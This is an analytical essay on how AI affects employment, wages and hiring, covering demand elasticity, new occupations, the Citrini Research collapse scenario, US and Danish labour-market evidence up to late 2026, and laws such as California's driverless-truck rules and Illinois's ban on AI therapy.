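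A tax on all AI could backfire, because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues instead recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones. Their model is theoretical, so a government can't use it to determine which state its economy is in. A tax office would also struggle to separate the two uses, since one subscription can serve both.

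There is some direct evidence that AI weakens skills. Autor describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before its introduction, but in only 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Autor warns that the study had no comparison group and no independent count of how many growths there were to find. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on people who were still learning, in which participants who used AI acquired fewer skills.

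AI could also make learning faster, for example by giving a junior practice cases and immediate feedback. But firms would have to pay people to practise work that a machine already does, which would be worthwhile only if they still expected to need human experts ten years later. If they expect AI to do the senior work by then, they will stop training juniors now, and if they are wrong, it will take a decade to train replacements.

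## Whether cheaper output and new work replace lost jobs

How many people a firm trains and employs also depends on how much it can sell. Suppose AI halves the price of a will. Some people who couldn't afford one before now buy one, which creates more work for lawyers. People who would have paid the old price spend the savings on other things, such as restaurant meals, which creates more work for cooks. Someone may also use AI to start a new kind of business and hire people for jobs that don't exist yet.

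These three offsets depend on different things, so one could fail while the others worked. People who claim that technology creates more jobs than it destroys usually don't distinguish between them. Theory alone can't determine whether the offsets outweigh the losses, and Liu et al. (2025) point out that systematic evidence on the long run is limited.

### When a lower price creates jobs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. If pass-through is full, wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, the effect of productivity on jobs follows in three steps:

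1. Each worker produces *g* times as much, so the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level.
2. At an elasticity of *ε*, sales rise to *g*^*ε* times their old level.
3. The number of workers is sales divided by output per worker, so it changes by a factor of *g*^*ε*/*g*, or *g*^(*ε*−1).

If productivity doubles, employment falls by 29 per cent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1 and rises by 41 per cent when it is 1.5.

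When labour is only part of the cost, demand must be more elastic for employment to grow. If labour is half the cost, doubling its productivity lowers the price by a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54 per cent, but each sale needs half as much labour, so employment falls by 23 per cent. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4. The results are the same if labour is the whole cost but a seller with few competitors keeps half the saving as profit.

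Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries and found that automation at first increased employment in all three because demand was highly elastic. When cloth was expensive, most families owned few clothes and bought noticeably more whenever the price fell. Once they had enough, further price cuts added few sales, and employment fell. Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that all three industries added jobs for many decades while productivity was rising very fast.

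Bessen (2018) estimates that the price elasticity of demand fell from 2.1–6.8 to 0.02–0.16 over more than a century. At an elasticity of 2.1, doubling productivity more than doubles employment, while at 0.16 it cuts employment by 44 per cent. Demand for food has long been inelastic, because people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper. Around two fifths of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now.

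Imas thinks that whether exposure to AI helps or hurts workers depends on the elasticity of demand and the number of tasks in a job. Elasticity probably varies a lot across office work. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they are, whereas many people with a legal problem currently go without a lawyer. Even where demand is elastic, the growth stage could be short. Textile prices took generations to fall far enough to satisfy most buyers, but AI might cut the price of some services as much within a few years.

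The rule also assumes that extra sales need extra people. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same openings as people, at 70 per cent of the human wage. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by 4.1 points at an elasticity of 2 and by 0.3 points at 8. Firms expanded, but AI filled about a third of all positions.

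In Fofanah's simulation, expensive AI raised unemployment more than cheap AI did. When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points at an elasticity of 2, because firms had little reason to expand and AI still won many of the openings. The simulation has only 300 job seekers, 25 firms and fixed wages, so its numbers don't describe a real economy. But AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* reaches a similar conclusion from price effects and bottlenecks. It argues that workers would do better if AI were far better than people at the jobs it takes, because AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person takes the job without saving customers much money.

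### Where the saved money goes

When customers don't want more of the cheaper product, their savings can still create jobs elsewhere. For example, a city might spend $10 million a year on 100 accountants who earn $100,000 each. If AI lets 50 of them do all the work, the bill falls to $5 million. If customers spend the other $5 million on restaurants and home care, where a worker earns $50,000, they pay for 100 new jobs. This example counts only wages and ignores other costs, including the cost of AI. The city now has 150 jobs instead of 100, but average pay has fallen to about $67,000, and an accountant who becomes a waiter has lost half her income.

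As other things get cheaper, people might spend a growing share of their money on services they value because a person provides them. Concert audiences usually come to see a human performer, and many parents want a person to look after their children even if a machine could do it safely. Better AI can't take over such work if customers are paying partly for a person to do it. These services could employ many of the people who used to work in offices.

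Few people may have the money to buy services provided by other people. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all of the extra $11 trillion of output in 2030 goes to owners of capital. If the owners spent a tenth of that on such services, it would pay for 22 million jobs at $50,000 each, but the jobs would depend on what a fairly small group of people wanted to buy. Displaced workers could also sell services to one another, though they would still need to earn enough from outside the group to pay for housing, energy and food.

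### New occupations since 1940

Economists can count new occupations only after they appear. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate by David Autor and three colleagues that about six in ten Americans working in 2018 had a job title that nobody had held in 1940. For professionals, the figure was 74 per cent.

This is good evidence that work changes a great deal within a lifetime, but weaker evidence that new work replaces jobs lost to automation. A new title can describe an old job, and new occupations also appear for reasons unrelated to automation. The count also depends heavily on the method. In the data from Autor and his colleagues, titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent of employment in 2000, whereas the economist Jeffrey Lin puts new work at 4.4 per cent that year. Titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9 per cent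 in 2018, less than the 11.4 per cent for the 1990s titles, even though they had almost twice as long to appear.

Esposito and Zhang also compare the labour in new job titles from 1990 to 2018 with the labour lost in shrinking occupations. New work was 1.09 times the losses if occupations that grew more slowly than total employment count as shrinking, and 2.92 times the losses if only absolute falls count. They call this an accounting exercise because it doesn't show which losses automation caused.

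### Why losses may come before new jobs

Even if new work eventually makes up for the lost jobs, it may arrive years later. Esposito and Zhang, both of the company micro1, give the example of a software business that uses AI to answer support tickets. The business already has a product, customers and tickets waiting, so it can save labour as soon as the AI works well enough. An entrepreneur who uses the same AI to write a new program still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and win customers. She may work alone for a long time before hiring anyone.

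There was a similar split between old and new firms in the computing era. From 1982 to 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that had first hired in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of all payroll jobs. However, a firm in its first year can only add jobs, so new firms would look like the source of job growth even without a new technology.

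Comparing industries gives a better test. In industries whose exposure to automation patents was one standard deviation above average, older firms had lost an extra 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment by 1982, while newer firms had gained less than 1 per cent. These early losses are well established. By 1998 the estimated loss was 9 per cent and the estimated gain 6 per cent, but neither figure is reliably different from zero, so the evidence for a later recovery is only suggestive.

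Esposito and Zhang simulate the same sequence for AI. In their model, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient, and starting a new project takes 25 per cent less of one kind of founder effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6 per cent and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by 0.23 per cent and recover in just under seven years. Whether hours end up above or below their old level depends on how much extra leisure people choose as they get richer.

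Early job figures could make the losses look worse than they are, because new work may be counted late. If new work takes one to three years to appear in payroll records, the dip of 0.23 per cent shows up as 0.6 to 1.0 per cent, and the recovery seems to take eight to twelve years.

The model assumes that every new product needs some paid human work, so it can't be used to test whether AI will do the new jobs too. A 50 per cent efficiency gain is also modest, equivalent to cutting the price of compute by a third. The token prices that Flight tracked fell by more than that in the summer of 2026 alone.

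### The Citrini scenario

The best-known scenario of economic collapse starts from the assumption that AI will do most of the new jobs. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay by an investment research firm, takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. In it, AI keeps improving at exactly the tasks that displaced people would move to. Citrini Research calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". It describes a chain of events:

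1. Firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
2. Displaced workers spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and people like her push down pay for everyone already doing such work. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a small number of lost jobs causes a large fall in sales.
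3. Companies with falling sales protect their profits by automating more, which leads to more layoffs.
4. The trouble spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans that life insurers helped to fund, and well-paid homeowners struggle with mortgages that were safe when banks made them.
5. Tax revenue falls just as more people need support, while politicians argue about what to do.

In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent by June 2028, share prices are 38 per cent below their peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent. Firms cut investment in an ordinary recession, and the slump eventually corrects itself, but here they keep buying AI because it costs less than the staff it replaces.

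Citrini Research also doubts that people value some services for the human contact. In its scenario, estate agents lose most of their commission once AI can search and negotiate for buyers, because customers had been paying for convenience rather than a relationship. That is plausible for estate agents, but much less so for nurseries or concerts.

The essay attracted a lot of attention. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it may have contributed to that week's fall in the stock market.

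### Whether demand has to fall

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports Frank Flight's reply to the essay. Flight, who had also argued that the cost of compute would limit automation, says that higher productivity lowers costs, so either prices fall or profits rise. Lower prices leave customers with more to spend, and owners spend their profits, reinvest them or pay tax on them. He argues that demand could collapse only if labour income collapsed and owners spent nothing. He adds that Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week was wrong because Keynes underestimated how many new things people would want.

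In reply to the scenario, Flight correctly points out that Citrini Research counts the revenue that estate agents, insurers and delivery apps lose when AI finds better deals, but largely ignores what their customers save. If the commission on a $500,000 house falls from 2.5 to 1 per cent, the agent loses $7,500 that somebody else can then spend.

But demand can fall even if owners spend some of their profits. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers, who would have spent $85 of it, to owners, who spend $35. Consumer spending falls by $50, and total demand falls too unless investment or government spending fills the gap. A boom in data centres or lower interest rates could fill it for a while. Cheaper goods also don't reduce the payments on an existing mortgage, so a borrower whose pay has fallen can still fall behind.

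Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns the scenario into a formal model, which can be written as:

change in labour share = new work − direct displacement − *β* × shortfall in sales

Here *β* is how strongly firms respond to disappointing sales by automating more. New work increases as AI improves, but less than proportionally, because it requires training, new rules and reorganised firms. If new work keeps up with displacement, the labour share holds steady. If displacement is somewhat faster, the labour share settles at a lower level. If AI improves much faster than institutions adapt, falling sales and automation reinforce each other, and the labour share falls towards zero unless the government redistributes income.

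Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median case new work absorbed the displacement, but in about 14 per cent of cases demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. Chen chose some of them to strengthen the feedback. For example, owners in the model spend only 15 per cent of their income, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in the research Chen cites.

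The exact point at which the feedback takes over is also doubtful. In the main text's short proof, the stability condition as printed gets easier to meet when displacement speeds up, the opposite of what Chen concludes. The simulations are more useful for illustrating how much the speed of the response matters. With rapid AI progress, large transfers that begin within six months keep the labour share above 40 per cent, whereas without transfers it falls towards zero.

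### What a slow recovery costs

An offset that comes late can help a country without helping the people who lost their jobs. Demand for cloth in early nineteenth-century Britain was highly elastic, so as cloth got cheaper, sales grew enormously and the mills hired more people. But handloom weavers' earnings fell for decades as they competed with power looms, and most of the factory jobs went to other people.

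Workers in other trades also waited a long time for higher pay. The economist Robert Allen uses the term "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, for the period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that Allen believes the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s, which would be longer than most working lives.

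The China trade shock is a more recent example. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* cites estimates that cheap Chinese imports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) write in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that employment in the most affected places generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market. Very few of those who had lost their jobs contributed to the recovery.

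Losing a job can also damage people's health. A study cited by Dynan and colleagues found that men who lost long-held jobs died at much higher rates in the following year, and at somewhat higher rates for at least two decades. Dynan and colleagues expect AI to affect particular occupations across many places, so it is less likely to harm the economies of whole towns as the China shock did. But this wouldn't make it any easier for displaced workers to find jobs that fit their skills.

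### Four scenarios for the next thirty years

Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios with the Congressional Budget Office's projections. The productivity figures measure total factor productivity in private nonfarm businesses.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
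| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

New jobs appear in the third scenario, but too slowly to keep everyone in work, and about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time, according to the Harvard Gazette. If each took two years to find a job, 1.5 million people would lose their jobs every year, close to the total for the China shock over seven years.

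In the fourth scenario, GDP is about 35 per cent higher after thirty years than it would be without AI, but people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without it. Rich owners tend to save a lot, so Dynan and colleagues see a greater risk that demand will fall short for long periods, not only in recessions. They don't model the shortfall, but their concern means that the central worry of the Citrini scenario can't be dismissed as a simple economic mistake.

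Dynan and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their four scenarios. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that he thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most people who lose their jobs will find new work. All four scenarios are much slower than Citrini's. The fourth adds two percentage points to unemployment over thirty years, while Citrini's adds about six in roughly two years. Retirements could absorb most of the increase in the fourth scenario but very little of the increase in Citrini's.

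## What employment data show up to late 2026

Employment data from the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 give some early evidence about whether disruption is being delayed or offset. If slow adoption is delaying it, firms should be using little AI and employment should barely have changed. If new demand and new work are offsetting it, firms should be using AI heavily while people move between tasks and industries. Displacement could also be hidden, with employers keeping their existing staff but hiring fewer beginners.

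| | Delay | Offset | Hidden displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in exposed jobs | Low, or only for small tasks | High | High |
| Layoffs | Few | Some, but people find other work | Few |
| Hiring of beginners | Normal | Falls in some occupations, rises in others | Falls, with no equal rise elsewhere |
| Mix of tasks and occupations | Stable | Changes quickly | Changes slowly, as older workers leave |

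### Why a flat unemployment rate proves little

The unemployment rate could stay flat in all three cases. If 1,000 people want work and 50 can't find it, the rate is 5 per cent.

- If firms barely use AI, nobody's job changes and the rate stays at 5 per cent.
- If AI eliminates 60 office jobs and everyone who held them finds work in care homes, the rate is still 5 per cent, although 60 people have changed occupation and may earn less.
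- If ten workers retire, employers don't replace them, and the ten graduates who would have got those jobs stay at university, the rate is still about 5 per cent. People who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed.

### Small changes in the totals

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, or the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should be losing share unusually fast. In an article for Brookings, its researchers reported that the mix was broadly stable for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. An early 2026 update, summarised by the news site Briefly, found that the mix was changing, but not fast enough to signal a massive shift. Unemployed people from highly exposed jobs were also out of work for no longer than before. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale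 analysis finds* describes similar results in June 2026.

The mix of occupations has not changed much, which is good evidence against rapid displacement across the economy. It is also evidence that workers have not offset much of the disruption by changing occupations, since that would change the mix too. But the mix can't show whether people are doing different tasks in the same occupation, or whether firms have stopped hiring beginners.

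Some occupations are shrinking. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has listed 18 that it expects AI to affect. According to Business Standard's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, employment in them fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent. Without medical secretaries, whose number is growing quickly because healthcare is growing, employment in the group fell by 1.6 per cent. These figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused, because there is no comparison with similar occupations that AI doesn't affect.

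Software developers are an even clearer case of exposure to AI without job losses. Guy Berger, who writes about the labour market, thinks AI has changed their work more than it has changed most jobs. Yet he notes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) that their share of US employment rose over the past year.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute (a labour-market research group) and RAISE US (which tests programmes to help workers adapt to AI) published a much larger figure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs.

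Of the 1.5 million missing jobs, only about 700,000 existed in April 2023. The earlier trend implied the other 800,000, but employers had not created them by then. The total therefore depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown by 0.2 percentage points a year less after 2019 anyway, for example because the workforce was ageing, the shortfall would be almost a third smaller. The report mentions interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic back RAISE US, according to *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (Chalfant, 2026).

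### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of hidden displacement comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time staff at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

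The 19 per cent measures the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. For every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 were in exposed jobs and 430 in other jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were about 507 and 473, so the total had fallen by only 2 per cent. A young worker who takes a less exposed job because she can't find an exposed one widens the gap by both lowering the first number and raising the second. If 20 of the 473 had found exposed jobs instead, the gap would have been only 12 per cent. But employment in older age groups grew by as much as 11 per cent over the same period, so moves into less exposed jobs haven't fully made up for the decline.

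Even a gap this large hardly affects total employment, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young people leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as the rate for other young workers. The decline in employment is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to distinguish this use from getting help with a task people do themselves. Employment growth for young workers was about 10 per cent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the first kind of use, and the effect shrank steadily with age. The second kind had no clear effect on young workers but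 was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The ADP sample also has few small firms, so some of the missing young workers may be working at firms outside it.

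### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

AI spread at a time when much else was changing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by June 2026, in firms that were in the data from 2018:

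| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

After the study's first version appeared, economists at Google attributed the gap to higher interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Adjusting for rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, when the effects were strongest in goods-producing industries, so it could miss harm to office hiring from the 2022 rate increases.

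Pandemic hiring explains part of the decline. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The end of the boom can't by itself explain the other 17, which took exposed jobs well below their earlier position. But the decline began two years before ChatGPT, so something else must have started it, and that cause may have continued.

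Remote work could make beginners less attractive to employers if beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and find that the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but the two papers measure seniority differently, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

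Of the three adjustments, the one for education reduces the gap most, from 17.9 points to 9.1. It may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, 17.9 is the better estimate. But if graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9.1 is better. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points could be due to chance.

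There is evidence that graduates' difficulties in finding work began long before AI. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in March 2026, against 4.2 per cent overall, according to New York Fed figures in NDTV Profit's *Companies Building AI Future Hiring Aggressively*. But All4Ed (2026) cites Cleveland Fed research showing that graduates' chances of finding a job have been declining for decades. Their advantage over people with only a high school education is now the smallest since the late 1970s.

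Firms may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. A chief executive may prefer to present layoffs as progress rather than admit that sales are weak. Layoff announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, and they could also understate it. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs from October 2025 during a push into AI but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly. AI washing can't explain the gap among young workers, because payroll records don't depend on the reasons employers give.

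### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Comparing people and workplaces within the same occupation is a better test, because occupations differ in many ways. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where hiring and firing are about as easy as in the United States. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation.

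Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed. After ChatGPT's launch, the two groups' earnings moved together closely enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The same was true of daily users and of people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer young people or lose more of them than other workplaces did. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper where employers encouraged chatbot use. This finding is the strongest evidence that AI did not cause the early decline.

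The survey also found signs of offsetting effects within jobs. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other Danish workers. But people often change occupation to earn more, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

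These results are also consistent with a delayed effect. Even where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the chatbots and training, only 28 per cent of workers used them daily. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. If firms that didn't use AI hired fewer beginners because they expected to use it soon, comparing them with firms that already used it would understate AI's effect on hiring.

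About two thirds of the American gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the ADP sample had opened by 2024. Yet in the St. Louis survey that August, generative AI was involved in at most 3.5 per cent of work hours. Use was probably higher in exposed jobs, but it is hard to see how it could have caused a 13-point gap so soon. Other causes, or employers' expectations about AI, probably account for much of the early gap. Berger points out that uncertainty about AI could affect the labour market even if AI automates nothing. More capable AI is a more plausible explanation for the widening since 2024.

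### What has happened to pay

Evidence on pay is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs more exposed to AI and jobs less exposed to it, though their data leave out bonuses and stock. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

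In contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in occupations with heavy AI use after 2023, with no effect on employment. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, and concludes that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But the fall is largest for service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and top earners show no significant effect. This pattern is strange for a technology used mainly for office work, and suggests that something else was slowing low-paid workers' wages at the time.

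### Comparing heavy and light users of AI

The most useful evidence would compare employment and pay in the same occupation across firms that use AI to different degrees. If slow adoption is the main reason for stable employment, the few firms that already use AI heavily should be cutting staff, and losses should spread as other firms use it more. If the disruption is being offset, heavy users should keep or add staff, or the people who leave should find jobs that pay about as well. If displacement is hidden, heavy users should keep their experienced staff but hire fewer beginners than light users do. Entry-level hiring in fields where AI use is already high, such as software and customer service, is therefore likely to give the earliest warning.

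Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison because the firms in their data are anonymous. Instead, they group US states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This is consistent with AI reducing their employment, but states with heavy use may have more technology firms or more remote work.

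Even a comparison between firms could mislead if they compete with each other. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 staff, while the other shrinks to 75. Comparing them would make AI appear to add jobs, even though the two firms together employ 15 fewer people than before. Researchers would have to add up employment across the whole market and follow the people who left to their next jobs. They could do both by linking a new round of the Danish survey to records for 2025 and 2026, which cover every employer in the country and track people as they move between employers.

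## Laws, licences and labour agreements that restrict AI

Employment can also hold up because a law, a professional licence or a union contract limits how employers can use AI. These rules differ in how many jobs they protect and for how long. Some protect jobs only until an AI product passes its tests, while others reserve the work for people indefinitely. A few let employers give the work to AI but require them to pay the people who lose it.

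Safety laws for the most capable models mostly don't restrict how employers use them. California already requires safety protocols for large frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). An insurer can still replace its claims staff with one of these models. Such a law would slow automation only if it kept a model off the market or made it much more expensive.

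### Driverless trucks

Until 2026 California banned autonomous vehicles that weigh 10,001 pounds or more. The ban fully protected the state's truck drivers, but only while it lasted, so it delayed disruption. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes the product approval process that replaced it. Manufacturers must "begin with testing using a safety driver", then test without one, and only then apply to operate commercially.

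FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles, 100,000 of them in California. Twenty trucks each driving 500 miles a day would cover the full distance in 50 days. Writing the rules took at least eight years, so the ban probably caused far more delay than the testing will.

Approval also ends the delay permanently, which is why unions fight it. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get test permits. The Teamsters union has sued the state over the rules and says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of them, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). The union has an interest in a high estimate. But if the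 figure were right and the losses were spread evenly over ten years, 40,000 jobs would disappear each year, four times as many as retirements would free up at the 2.5 per cent a year assumed earlier.

California's new rules also hold manufacturers responsible when their autonomous cars break traffic laws. When police in San Bruno stopped an autonomous car for an illegal U-turn, they had no driver to cite. Officers can now send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance", and the state can restrict the manufacturer's permit.

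Liability for errors delays automation until errors are rare enough that the savings exceed the expected damages. Suppose AI saves a firm $20 on each task but makes a mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $50,000 in damages. The expected damages are $50 a task, so the firm keeps using people. AI becomes worthwhile once it makes fewer than one mistake in 2,500 tasks. If the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, the pace Mertens and colleagues found for text-based tasks, reaching that threshold would take three to four years.

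### A licence to practise therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, requires therapy to be "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Therapists may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". They may use it to schedule appointments, process bills and prepare notes, but remain fully responsible for what it produces. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

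The law protects therapists' jobs well because it covers therapy sessions, the part of their work that takes the most time. Using AI for paperwork does not shorten those sessions. The law does not protect the jobs of clinics' billing clerks.

The Illinois act's stated purpose is consumer protection, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) quotes a description that adds "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. If Illinois repealed the law, the threat to those jobs would return in full, so the law, like income support, offsets disruption only while it keeps its political backing. It also moves income to therapists from clients and insurers, who might otherwise have had a cheaper service.

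### Five hundred signatures a day

The Illinois act is much looser about treatment plans, which AI can write subject to "review and approval by the licensed professional". A rule like this can keep a profession in existence even if most of its jobs disappear.

Suppose the law requires a doctor's signature on every scan report, and a region's hospitals produce 50,000 reports a day. Doctors who read the scans and write the reports themselves manage 50 a day each. If AI writes the reports, the number of doctors depends on how fast they sign:

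| Reports signed per doctor per day | Time for each in an eight-hour day | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 500 |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 250 |
| 500 | 58 seconds | 100 |

If each doctor signs 500 reports a day, every report still carries a doctor's name, but nine in ten of the jobs are gone. Keeping all the doctors employed would require ten times as many scans. If the change took ten years, about 250 of the doctors would retire and hospitals would dismiss another 650. The 100 who stayed might not earn more at first, because hundreds of qualified colleagues would want their jobs. A doctor with 58 seconds for each report is also unlikely to catch many of the mistakes that the signature is supposed to prevent.

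A minimum time per report would protect more jobs. If each report had to take at least five minutes, the hospitals would need about 520 doctors. They would have to pay for those minutes even after AI became so accurate that the extra checking found nothing.

California's newest laws also rely on human approval to limit AI. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979, one of 13 bills in the governor's signing announcement of 30 September 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. How many jobs this protects depends on how long professionals take to make those judgements.

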